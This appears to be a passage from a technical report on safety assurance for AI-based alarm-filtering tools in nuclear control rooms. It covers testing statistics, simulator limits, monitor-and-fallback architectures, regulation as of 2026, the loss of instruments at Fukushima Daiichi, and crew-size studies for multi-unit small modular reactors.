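| Can the crew stop it? | Level stable and coolant safely below its boiling point |

Designers could add these readings to N(x) in every plant state and exempt them from all filtering and suppression. Each function needs only a few, so they would add little clutter. The qualified part of the alarm system that EPRI recommends would be a sensible place for them, because it is designed to keep working when much of the control room has failed.

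## Evidence and rules for tools that learn from data

A neural network that decides which alarms to show has no written rules that engineers can compare with the crew's needs. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them when the network will hide a low-flow alarm.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), traces the problem to the specification. Developers usually choose a learned model because they cannot write down the right output for every input; if they could, ordinary software would be enough. The training data therefore take the place of a specification, and any gap in the data is also a gap in the specification.

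Testers of ordinary software concentrate on the thresholds where its behaviour changes. If a rule hides an alarm below 20% power, they test it just below and just above 20%, and can work out from the program's logic what happens elsewhere. They cannot make such inferences about a learned model, which may handle leaks of 50 and 100 gallons a minute correctly and fail at 70. Errors are also harder to fix, because retraining the model to correct one can change its output for any other input. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a different model.

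The last step is to test the finished tool on many accidents and count its failures. Under the procedure check, a test counts as a dangerous omission if the tool hides something the emergency procedures need in that plant state. Adelard warns that people usually have to judge an AI system's test results by hand, which limits the number of tests. Test results for an alarm tool are easier to judge because a computer can compare each display with the list of needed items.

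### What simulators leave out

Serious accidents are too rare to supply the test cases, so nearly all test cases and training data come from simulators. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) found that most machine-learning studies of plant operation and maintenance relied on simulated data. They also noted that training simulators are only as realistic as operator training requires.

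A simulator calculates the true state of the plant and normally passes it on as perfect sensor readings. Real instruments stick, drift and lose power. At both Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the control room had a false indication of a valve's position. A network trained only on true readings cannot learn from them that a reading can be wrong. Developers can add sensor faults to the simulated data, but only those they think of. A frozen reading is an obvious fault to include, but a level gauge that reads too high because the water in its reference pipe has boiled away is easier to overlook.

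Every simulator also simplifies the physics, and the simplifications matter most in severe accidents, where there is little real data to correct them. Adelard considers it hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because nobody can predict how a small inaccuracy in the data will affect the result. A network can also learn an accidental feature of its data. Adelard's example is a medical program that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-ray images, because most of the images showing disease came from that hospital. An alarm tool could make the same mistake if every simulated leak started at exactly full power.

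There are too many combinations of faults to cover them all. Fifty basic faults make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, not counting differences in size or timing. Developers have to choose a sample, and they are likely to pick combinations they already consider plausible.

When training and test cases come from the same set of simulator runs, as is common, any gap in the simulator affects both, so the test cannot reveal it. A second simulator, written by a different team, would be a better source of test cases. Logs of real reactor trips would also help. They cover mostly mild events, but they contain real sensor noise and equipment faults. Håkansson and Blackett recommend prioritising actual plant data for both training and validation.

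### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tool makes a dangerous omission in a fraction *q* of accidents. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent test accidents is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no dangerous omissions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such omissions is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests would be less than 5%.

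| Independent tests, none with an omission | 95% upper bound on the omission rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The same arithmetic applies to a proposal in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies. An AI system would inspect X-ray images of welds, and its developers would have to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of serious defects. Finding all 29 serious defects in a test set of 29 would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

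*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden project presented at PSAM 18, contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers may quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. Showing such a rate by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure. At half an hour each, they would occupy one simulator for 170 years. A thousand copies of the simulator could finish in about two months. The main obstacle is that nobody could devise three million accidents that differ from one another in ways that matter.

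An alarm tool may not need to be that reliable, because an omission does harm only if there is an accident and the crew fails to find the information elsewhere. But even a claim that the omission rate is below 1% can easily be overstated. One omission in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then retrain the tool to correct the error, they need 300 new cases, because the old results came from a different model. They should also disclose how many versions they tried. If 20 versions each had a true omission rate of 1% and each was tested on a separate set of 300 cases, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had no omissions.

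### Why variants do not count as new cases

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often produce 300 cases by running ten accidents in 30 variants each, with slightly different leak sizes or starting temperatures. If the tool has learned to treat a low-flow alarm as unimportant in one of these accidents, it will probably hide the alarm in all 30 variants, so once it has handled the first variant correctly, the other 29 add little evidence that it is reliable.

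Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

*m* is the number of variants of each accident, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table shows the correction applied to 300 clean tests, with 30 variants of each of ten accidents.

| Similarity of results (ρ) | Effective number of cases | Approximate 95% upper bound |
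|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If no runs fail, a reviewer cannot tell whether failures cluster, and so cannot tell which row applies. A cautious reviewer would therefore count accidents instead of runs and use the last row. Variants are still useful for finding weaknesses, such as a leak size at which the tool's output suddenly changes.

The bound applies only to the population of accidents from which the tests came. If engineers select familiar textbook accidents, a test record without failures is weak evidence of how the tool will handle unfamiliar ones. Extra runs also cannot reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out.

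### Detecting unfamiliar events

Since tests cannot cover every accident, a tool needs some way to detect conditions unlike those in its training data. The simplest method checks whether each reading lies within the range in that data. This would probably have missed the main warning at Three Mile Island, where the pressuriser level was rising while the pressure fell, because each reading might have been within range even though the combination was unusual.

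A better detector measures how unusual the combination is. For two readings, a standard measure is:

d² = (a² − 2cab + b²) / (1 − c²)

*a* and *b* are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and *c* is their correlation in the training data. Suppose level and pressure usually move together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If the level is two standard deviations above average and the pressure is two below, d² is 80, although neither reading is any further from its average.

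Real tools have hundreds of inputs and need more complicated detectors, which learn to recognise familiar inputs from the same incomplete data as the tool. Adelard notes that some of these detectors also make the tool's predictions less accurate, and advises plants not to rely heavily on such detectors.

When the detector flags an event as unfamiliar, the tool can abstain, meaning it gives no answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accidents are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the familiar ones. The tool then abstains in 135 accidents. Of the remaining 865, ten are unfamiliar, so their share falls from 5% to about 1.2%. This is a useful improvement, but in those ten accidents the crew gets no warning that the event is unfamiliar. A tool that always abstained would never be wrong, so a test report should always give the abstention rate beside the error rate.

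Many models also output a confidence score with each answer, and developers could make the tool withhold its answer when the score is low. Adelard warns against treating this score as a probability or relying on it during operation, because there is little evidence that it matches the actual chance that the answer is right.

An advisory tool can leave its panel blank when it abstains, but an alarm filter has to fall back on the full alarm list or on ordinary rules, because a blank list would be dangerous. The crew might then see 20 alarms turn into 200 in the middle of an event. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes similar hazards when automation hands control to a person, including a handover that comes too late. In its example from the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control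 of a control rod let the reactor's power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds. An alarm tool can make the change less abrupt by keeping the full list on a neighbouring screen from the start.

### What explanations can add

An explanation could help the crew catch an error that the detector misses, but only if the explanation is correct. Adelard doubts that current methods can explain why a complex learned model produced a particular output. The model has learned statistical patterns and has no description of the plant to reason from. Simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow but may perform worse.

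Bye considers it more realistic to explain the grounds for a conclusion than the inner workings of the model. For an alarm tool, this could mean showing the readings that support a diagnosis beside those that contradict it. The operator can then check the diagnosis against the plant without needing to know how the network reached it, as with the table of entry conditions in Cho and Lee's design. This works less well for alarms the tool has filtered out, because an operator who cannot see an alarm has no reason to ask why it is missing.

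### Resting the safety claim on other systems

Adelard describes three claims a plant could make to justify using an AI system that will sometimes fail. The table applies them to alarm tools.

| Claim | Example | What the plant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The failure does no harm | The tool ranks alarms on an extra screen | The crew can act safely however the tool ranks them |
| Another system prevents the harm | Ordinary software restores any alarm that the procedures need | That software is correct, and the tool cannot interfere with it |
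| The tool removes more risk than it adds | Crews notice a second fault sooner | Tests with crews, including a comparison with tools that do not use AI |

The second claim is particularly attractive for alarm filtering. Let A(x) be the alarms that the network chooses to show in plant state *x*, and P(x) a protected set that ordinary software works out from the emergency procedures. The display shows both:

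S(x) = A(x) ∪ P(x)

The symbol ∪ means that an alarm appears if it is in either set. If P(x) contains everything in N(x), the items the crew needs, then S(x) does too, whatever the network selects. Engineers can check P(x) rule by rule. Combining the sets makes the list longer, and it guarantees only the items that the engineers have listed as needed.

ONR's trial discussions included a similar arrangement for nuclear waste. An AI system would pick out certain items by sight, and a separate gamma detector without AI would check their radioactivity. Current models pick out these items correctly about 80% of the time.

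Bye argues that where conventional systems work in parallel with an AI system, the safety claim can rest on the conventional systems and not on the AI. He suggests that AI could filter alarms as an additional adviser while operators continue to analyse the alarms themselves. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, work out the engineering for an AI system that controls equipment. They cite two 1993 studies showing that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates critical software needs, and conclude that designers should first reduce their need to trust the AI.

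In their preferred design, a monitor watches the plant and selects either the AI or the old control program to act in each control cycle. A separate safety system, such as the reactor trip, can still shut everything down. If the AI performs badly, it may cause unnecessary shutdowns, which cost money but leave the plant safe. The owner must prove that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system, which is a familiar engineering task.

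Safety is harder to prove without a separate safety system. The proof must show that the monitor will detect trouble early enough, that the old program can recover from the state the AI has left behind, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can block that recovery. This is feasible only if the plant changes slowly enough to switch to the old program in time.

### The crew as a path around the safety systems

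Winther and Fredriksen's argument is weakest for an advisory tool because they expressly leave out the interaction between people and AI. Operators can act on the reactor's safety systems even if the tool has no connection to them. At Three Mile Island, operators throttled the emergency pumps because they misunderstood the water level. A tool that supported their misunderstanding could have contributed to the same damage without sending any commands to the plant. Adelard raises the same concern about AI systems that seem separate from safety functions but inform the people who control them.

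Defenders of the design can reply that the crew has independent protection too, but this is convincing only for a tool that adds advice and leaves the ordinary alarms alone. The crew can then still see those alarms, and symptom-based procedures set out when operators may stop the pumps, whatever the tool's diagnosis. Bye adds that analysts can already use established methods for estimating human error to study how operators work with automation, and should apply the same methods to AI.

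Even for advice alone, somebody has to measure the effect on the crew. Suppose that crews without a tool choose a wrong action in 2% of events. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, they do so in 1% of events when the advice is right and 20% when it is wrong. Their overall error rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The tool has almost no net benefit, even though its advice is usually right. If wrong advice misled crews more than 21% of the time, the tool would do more harm than good.

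Plants could test whether wrong advice misleads crews by giving it to them on a simulator. If each of 13 crews faced one such event and none was misled, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such events that mislead a crew would be just under 21%. With six crews, the number in Brookhaven National Laboratory's experiment at Halden, the bound would be 39%. The test is feasible, but it would need more crews than many past experiments used.

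### Rules and guidance in late 2026

Nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing safety rules to AI. They have added principles and research reports, but few detailed requirements. The main joint statement by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It covers established engineering principles, human factors, system architecture, management over the system's lifetime and the documents that justify its use. Håkansson and Blackett report that the three regulators thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely to be ready soon and recommended starting from existing nuclear standards.

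The US NRC's AI strategic plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Under the plan, systems that depend less on people may face closer scrutiny, and NRC staff are to assess whether the agency's guides and inspection procedures need to change. The NRC's general criteria for alarm displays remain the most specific US guidance for alarm tools that learn from data.

British law sets goals and leaves the method to the plant owner, who must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner stays legally responsible even if a supplier builds the AI system. In its April 2026 report, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found no fundamental conflict between these rules and the proposals to use AI for welds and waste. But the report is not a formal regulatory position, and both proposals involve analysing images, a narrower task than interpreting an alarm flood. ONR acknowledges that research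 has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure could have serious consequences, but it sees signs that the right architecture could provide enough assurance in some applications.

Adelard recommends that regulators develop methods for AI systems that inform, advise or have limited control before considering full autonomy. Most alarm tools inform or advise. They can still cause harm, since Adelard lists missing information among the failures that operators find hardest to notice.

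Håkansson and Blackett call for common guidelines and safety requirements. The views in their report are their own, and the Swedish regulator that commissioned it decided only to monitor developments and spread knowledge among its staff.

International guidance is also at an early stage. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes adoption as limited to pilot projects and a few deployments. The IAEA had planned to publish a separate document on AI and nuclear safety in late 2024, but was still preparing it when ONR published its report. Work by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, is more relevant to control rooms. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants in the NEA's RegLab project wrote a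 mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists several layers of protection and better training among the project's recommendations.

The European Union has gone further with a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Chemical production is not on that list, although the Act's separate rules for products such as machinery may cover some of its equipment. A safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. An alarm filter at a power station could well meet this definition, while a program that searches old maintenance reports probably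 would not. An advisory tool's status would depend on its intended use and what could happen if it failed.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and disregard its output. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", a fair question about a network whose outputs nobody can explain.

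The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Plant owners can find the date that applies to them in the Act as amended, rather than in the 2024 text.

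## Accidents at several reactors at once

A multi-unit accident damages or threatens two or more units on a site at the same time. An outside event that strikes every unit, such as an earthquake or a flood, can cause one. So can the failure of equipment that several units share, such as a switchyard or a water supply. An accident in one unit can also spread to its neighbours through an explosion, radiation or a disturbance in the site's electrical system.

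Nearly all the risk of accidents at several reactors at once comes from causes that the units share. Suppose each of six units has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and the accidents are independent. The chance that two units have accidents within a week of each other is about one in 175 million per year. A flood that disables all six units once in 10,000 years is about 17,500 times as likely. A safety study that treats the units as independent will miss this shared risk.

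Storrick (2007), in *Emergency Response Guideline Development*, examined how an accident in one unit could affect the others in IRIS, a small reactor that Westinghouse was designing so that one crew could run several units. He assumed that the units shared nothing important except the electrical system. On that assumption, an accident in one unit could at worst trip the turbines of the others or cut off their outside power. He advised the designers to check this again as the design progressed. In 2011, the units at Fukushima Daiichi affected one another in several ways that did not involve electricity.

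### The loss of instruments at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had six boiling water reactors and one control room for each pair. When an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started in all six units. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. No AI tool was involved in the accident.

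A reactor of this type needs two kinds of electricity. Alternating current (AC), from the grid or the diesel generators, drives the large pumps. Direct current (DC), from batteries, runs instruments and controls and moves some of the valves. The plant could cope without AC power for eight hours if the batteries worked, but the water reached some of the batteries too. The table shows what power was left, according to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident.

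| Control room | Unit | AC power | DC power | Readings in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 1 | Lost | Lost | No reactor level or pressure |
| | 2 | Lost | Lost | No reactor level or pressure |
| Units 3 and 4 | 3 | Lost | Available | Available |
| | 4 | Lost | Lost | No readings for the spent fuel pool |
| Units 5 and 6 | 5 | Lost | Available | Available |
| | 6 | One diesel generator | Available | Available |

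The generators also show how shared equipment can fail. Two air-cooled generators, one each for Units 2 and 4, seemed undamaged, but their switchgear was in the flooded basement of a building that served the whole site.

The crew of Units 1 and 2 lost their alarms to the power failure instead of being flooded with them. An alarm needs power for its sensor, logic and light, so a dark tile no longer showed whether a reading was normal. The data recorders stopped, and the room lights went out, leaving only the emergency lights on Unit 1's side. TEPCO (2012) told a workshop that in this condition the operator "can NOT know plant condition" until one kind of power returns. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee later had to reconstruct events from alarm printouts, recorder charts, operators' notes and interviews.

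Operators can follow symptom-based procedures without diagnosing the accident, but they need instrument readings. At Fukushima Daiichi, the crews of Units 3, 5 and 6 could keep using them. The crews of Units 1, 2 and 4 had no procedure for losing AC and DC power together.

The crews reported what they did learn to the site's emergency response centre by voice. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the committee's interim report, describes how staff there wrote the readings on whiteboards. The leader of the operation team read the reports out over a microphone to the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and a teleconference link carried them to TEPCO's headquarters. Yoshida had to use this information to direct the response for all six units.

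### Unit 1's isolation condenser

Unit 1 had an emergency cooling system, the isolation condenser, that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in tanks of cold water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours of cooling. After the earthquake the system started automatically and cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped it, as their procedures required. They then turned one of its two loops on and off by hand to control the pressure, and the system was off when the tsunami struck.

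Each loop of the condenser had several valves in a row, and all of them had to be open for it to work. The valves inside the containment ran on AC power. If they lost AC power first, they stayed in position, but if they lost their DC control power first, they closed automatically. Nobody knew which supply had failed first, so they couldn't tell how far open the valves were. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the loss of power had closed them almost completely, and that the condenser did not work from then on.

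The evidence reached the crew in fragments over the next eight hours or so. The IAEA's first technical volume gives the times:

- **16:42.** A water-level gauge came back for an unknown reason and put the water 2.53 metres above the fuel. TEPCO withdrew the emergency declaration it had made nine minutes earlier.
- **16:56.** The level dropped off the bottom of the gauge's scale. It had been falling by 2.6 metres an hour.
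- **17:15.** Engineers in the emergency centre estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour.
- **18:18.** Some indicator lamps were working again and showed two of the condenser's valves closed. The operators opened them and saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped.
- **18:25.** The operators closed one of the valves again because they doubted that the condenser was sound. Nobody told the emergency centre.
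- **20:07.** An operator went into the reactor building and read the pressure on a local gauge. It was about 70 bar, close to normal operating pressure, which was further evidence that the condenser was not working.
- **21:19.** Workers connected batteries to a level gauge, which put the water 20 centimetres above the fuel.
- **21:51.** Two operators reported that a dosimeter had recorded 0.8 millisieverts in about ten seconds at the entrance to the building.
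- **23:50.** The first reading of the containment pressure was 6 bar, above the design maximum of 5.28.

The 17:15 estimate was a good warning, but the 21:19 reading contradicted it and was almost certainly false. The gauge worked by comparing the water in the reactor with the water in a reference pipe that should always be full. As the containment heated up, water in that pipe probably evaporated. If density changes are ignored, the error is simple:

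displayed level = actual level + height of water lost from the reference pipe

If the pipe lost 3 metres of water, for example, a level 2.8 metres below the top of the fuel would read as 20 centimetres above it. The display would look normal, and the error would grow as conditions got worse. At 02:30 one channel showed the level 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel, and another showed it 53 centimetres above. This disagreement was the clearest sign in the control room that the gauges were unreliable.

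Unit 2 had the opposite problem. Its steam-driven cooling pump was running, but the crew could not tell and assumed it had failed. At 21:01 the emergency centre told the government that Unit 2's fuel would be uncovered at around 21:40, and the government then ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave. A team reached the pump room at 02:10 and found the system working. The emergency centre heard this at 02:55, about 11 hours after the control room lost its readings.

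Even then the news did not reach everyone. At a press conference at 03:06, the head of Japan's nuclear regulator knew that Unit 2 had cooling and expected the operators to vent Unit 1 first. The TEPCO managing director beside him still believed that Unit 1's condenser was working and expected them to start with Unit 2.

### From one unit to the next

Hot fuel reacts with steam to make hydrogen, and hydrogen leaked into Unit 1's reactor building. After nearly 24 hours of work, crews connected a seawater line to Unit 1 and a temporary power supply for Units 1 and 2, but the building exploded minutes later. The table shows how this and later events affected the rest of the site.

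| Time | Event | Effect on other units or on shared resources |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 15:36 | Explosion at Unit 1 | Damaged the new power cables; most of the staff left the control rooms of Units 1 to 4 |
| 13 March, 05:21 | Work began on a water line for Unit 3, which had lost its cooling | Fire engines left Units 5 and 6 to help |
| 14 March, 01:10 | The seawater pit ran low | Unit 3 got the remaining water, and Unit 1 got none |
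| 14 March, 11:01 | Explosion at Unit 3 | Damaged hoses and fire engines just as Unit 1 was about to get water again |
| 15 March, soon after 06:00 | Explosion at Unit 4 | Hydrogen from Unit 3 had collected in Unit 4's building |

Unit 4's building exploded even though its reactor contained no fuel. The fuel was in a storage pool, and at first people feared that the pool had boiled dry. Units 3 and 4 released gas through the same exhaust stack. When operators vented Unit 3's containment, some of the gas flowed backwards through Unit 4's ventilation pipes and into its building. Nobody could have foreseen this from the readings of Unit 4's reactor. Somebody would have had to connect the venting of Unit 3 with the layout of the pipes between the two units.

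Unit 1's accident also made it harder to watch the other reactors. As radiation rose on Unit 1's side of the shared control room, its operators moved to Unit 2's side and worked in full face masks. After the first explosion, the emergency centre ordered everyone except the three most senior staff out of the control rooms for Units 1 to 4. At the time, Unit 3 was relying on its second emergency cooling system because the first had stopped that morning.

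The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The government extended the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres. About 23,000 emergency workers had taken part in the response by December 2011, and the IAEA reports that 174 of them exceeded their original radiation limit.

### Dividing people, power and water

When only one reactor has an accident, the site can send all its staff and equipment there. At Fukushima Daiichi, several units needed the same staff and equipment at the same time.

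Unit 6's surviving generator could supply Unit 5 because TEPCO had installed a connecting line between the two units about a decade earlier. Such lines existed only within each pair of units, so the generator could not supply Units 1 to 4. Getting power to Unit 5 still took almost 16.5 hours.

The fire-protection tanks supplied Unit 1 with fresh water until 14:53 on 12 March, when they were almost empty. The only other source was seawater that the tsunami had left in a pit beside Unit 3. Both reactors later drew on that pit, and when it ran low it could supply only one.

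Workers could not always move to the next job, because they had already received part of their permitted radiation dose. The teams that were to open Unit 1's vent valves expected about 300 millisieverts an hour, so under the emergency limit of 100 millisieverts each person could stay for 17 minutes. In addition, no team was responsible for injecting water with fire engines, which was not among the planned emergency measures. Yoshida ordered preparations for it at 17:12 on 11 March, and the first water reached Unit 1 almost 11 hours later.

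Procedures written for one unit at a time do not settle conflicts over shared equipment. Two crews may follow the same step correctly and both try to use the same fire engine. Someone above both crews has to decide who gets it, and needs to know how much time each reactor has left.

A simple model shows how much depends on that knowledge. Let *T* be the time before damage begins in a unit and *a* the time a team needs to restore its cooling. If one team goes to unit A first and then to unit B, it saves both reactors if:

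a(A) ≤ T(A) and a(A) + a(B) ≤ T(B)

Suppose reactor A has 3 hours left and needs 2 hours of work, while reactor B has 5 hours left and needs 2.5 hours. The team always starts with the reactor it thinks has less time left.

| What the team believes | Where it goes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A has 3 hours and B has 5, which is correct | A | Both saved, B with half an hour to spare |
| A has 6 hours, because its level gauge reads too high | B | B saved, A's cooling restored 1.5 hours too late |
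| B has only 2.5 hours, because its gauges are dead and the team assumes the worst | B | B saved, A's cooling restored 1.5 hours too late |

The last row applies only to multi-unit accidents. Assuming the worst is usually the cautious choice with one reactor, but with two it can take help away from the reactor that needs it more. This could have happened on the first night at Fukushima Daiichi. Shortly after midnight Yoshida ordered preparations to vent both Unit 1 and Unit 2, and he put Unit 1 first only after he learned that Unit 2 still had cooling. Finding out that one reactor is safe can therefore be as useful as finding out that another is in danger. An alarm system signals only danger, and a tool that ranks alarms for each unit separately would not have helped Yoshida choose between them.

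### Twelve reactors in one control room

Small modular reactors would make these decisions part of an operator's ordinary job. They produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and a plant may have several. Running them all from one control room would require fewer staff, which is a large part of the business case. Most nuclear control rooms today serve one or two reactors, although some in Canada serve four.

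The American company NuScale planned to run twelve reactors from one control room with a minimum crew of three licensed operators. Flamand, who supervised the company's simulator team, explains the plan in *Rethinking operations through digital control room design* (2022). One operator watches all twelve reactors. When another takes control of one of them, an icon on the screens shows who is responsible for it. The supervisor assigns people to problems.

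The alarm system has three levels. "Notices" are routine messages. If a pump trips and the standby pump restores the flow, the operators see only a "caution". They see an "alarm" if the standby pump fails to start and somebody has to act. Clicking on an alarm opens the response procedure for the affected unit, so that operators do not carry out the steps on the wrong reactor. The system also continuously checks three safety functions on every reactor: shutdown, heat removal and containment isolation.

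NuScale's current design, which the NRC approved in May 2025, has six reactors instead of twelve. Each produces 77 megawatts, more than the reactors in the earlier design. The twelve-reactor control room is still the best-documented example of how many reactors a designer might put under the control of one room.

The main argument for such small crews is that the reactors can stay safe without operator action. NuScale's safety analysis does not rely on operator action in any accident that the plant is designed to withstand. Storrick similarly argued that IRIS would stay within regulatory limits for 72 hours without operator action, which would leave time to call in more people. But he was more cautious about staff numbers. His normal shift for three units had nine people, including three reactor operators, a supervisor and a technical adviser, and running six units with that shift was only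 a goal.

Fukushima Daiichi is a reason to examine this argument closely. Unit 1's isolation condenser also worked by gravity, but it depended on valves that closed when their control power failed. A newer design can avoid that failure if its valves move to the safe position when they lose power. The crew would still need to know that the valves had moved, on every reactor, after an event that might have disabled the instruments.

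### Experiments with several reactors

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project have studied small crews for more than two decades. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022) summarise two early experiments. In one, published in 2000, crews of four did better than crews of three in a conventional plant. In a simulated plant with passive safety systems, crews of two did better than crews of four, although the smaller crews reported a higher workload. The best crew size therefore seems to depend on the plant.

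The other experiment, in 2009, is closer to multi-unit operation. Crews of three controlled one or two simulated reactor processes. They completed their tasks better with one process, but their situation awareness was unexpectedly higher with two. They may have given up some tasks to keep an overview, or the heavier load may have led them to use the monitoring displays more. Some supervisors disliked having to prioritise one process when both needed attention.

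*Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 study in which two operators, tested separately, were each able to run three small reactors through scenarios that included reactor trips and a ruptured steam generator tube. Neither operator mistook one reactor for another, which the researchers had expected to be a risk.

The simulator's design limits what that result shows. Blackett (2023), in *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research*, points out that each reactor had its own desk and screens, and the operator had to walk to the right desk to control it. Confusion is much less likely with this layout than at a workstation that can open any reactor's controls. The simulator also had only 16 alarm tiles per reactor, and a researcher triggered extra alarm messages by hand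 from another computer. Because the simulator could not present several alarms from several reactors at once, the study did not test an alarm flood across units.

### Two operators or three for six reactors

The most relevant experiment used a better simulator with six reactors. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, tested 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden during 2022 and 2023. Four crews had two operators and four had three, and none was told how to divide the work. They worked at shared desks in front of a large screen with a separate area for each reactor. After a quiet first scenario, the scenarios grew harder, combining planned tasks with failures on one or more reactors. Most lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

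Most two-person crews gave each operator three reactors. Three-person crews gave each operator two, and often had one person watch all six while another carried out an action and the third checked it. The extra person made the clearest difference when one reactor's power began to rise abnormally. All four three-person crews noticed it on the large screen within seconds, while the two-person crews, who relied more on alarms, took at least a few minutes.

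The four fastest of the eight crews all had three people. If crew size made no difference, this would happen only once in 70 times. But the first two crews tested, apparently both two-person crews, had only classroom training, while the later crews practised on the simulator. Excluding those two crews raises the chance to one in 15. The result is plausible, but the test needs repeating with equal training for all crews.

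Both two-person and three-person crews were uncomfortable handling failures on several reactors at once. They preferred to handle one problem at a time and paused or postponed other tasks. Members of two-person crews tended to stop checking each other's actions. Three-person crews tried to keep up the checks, but the person monitoring all six reactors was sometimes called away to help and then monitored them less well. Crew members also talked less as the work became more complicated, and in some cases they made wrong assumptions about who was doing what.

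The two groups rated their workload similarly. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that the smaller crews kept their workload manageable by dropping checks and monitoring. If so, a crew could look safe on a workload questionnaire because it had skipped part of its job. The researchers call for clear rules on which tasks come first and doubt that one person can both supervise and operate for long periods.

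These scenarios were also much milder than the Fukushima Daiichi accident. They involved only accidents the reactors are designed to withstand, and the crews did not have to work through a long emergency. The experiment is useful for understanding how operators divide their attention, but it provides little evidence about a site where every unit is in serious trouble.

### Refineries, drones and intensive care

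People in other industries already watch many similar systems. For the NRC report *Multi-unit Operations in Non-nuclear Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and D'Agostino (2012) looked for lessons in three of these industries. They reviewed military research on drones and visited an oil refinery and a remote intensive care centre, where nurses watch patients in several distant hospitals.

| System | What one person watches | What helps | What goes wrong |
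|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Several aircraft, in research studies | Giving each operator particular aircraft | With more aircraft, performance falls and operators neglect some of them |
| Oil refinery | Up to three units, with about 2,000 indicators | Few alarms, each with a possible action; extra staff for start-ups and emergencies | Too much work for one operator, which engineers prevent by reassigning tasks |
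| Remote intensive care | About 30 patients per nurse | Red, yellow and green codes for how ill each patient is | Different record formats slow doctors down; no flexible display of many patients at once |

The drone studies help explain the confusion in Halden's six-reactor test. When operators shared a group of aircraft, each could assume somebody else was looking after a particular one. NuScale's ownership icon addresses this problem.

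At the refinery, one operator could manage alarms from several units on a single screen. But the refinery had only an estimated two critical alarms per shift across its nine processes, so operators rarely had to choose between urgent alarms. They also found it easy to tell the units apart because the units differed in size and layout. At the intensive care centre, differences between hospitals made the work harder. O'Hara and colleagues do not settle whether differences between units would help or hinder operators more in a nuclear plant. Small reactors on one site would probably start out nearly identical, which would make training easier but give operators fewer cues for telling them apart.

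The refinery and the intensive care centre handle emergencies in the same way. One person concentrates on the unit or patient in trouble, while colleagues take over the rest or extra staff come in. This works well when one patient gets worse and the other 29 are stable, but badly when one cause affects them all, because nobody has stable patients to hand over and every extra person is needed in several places.

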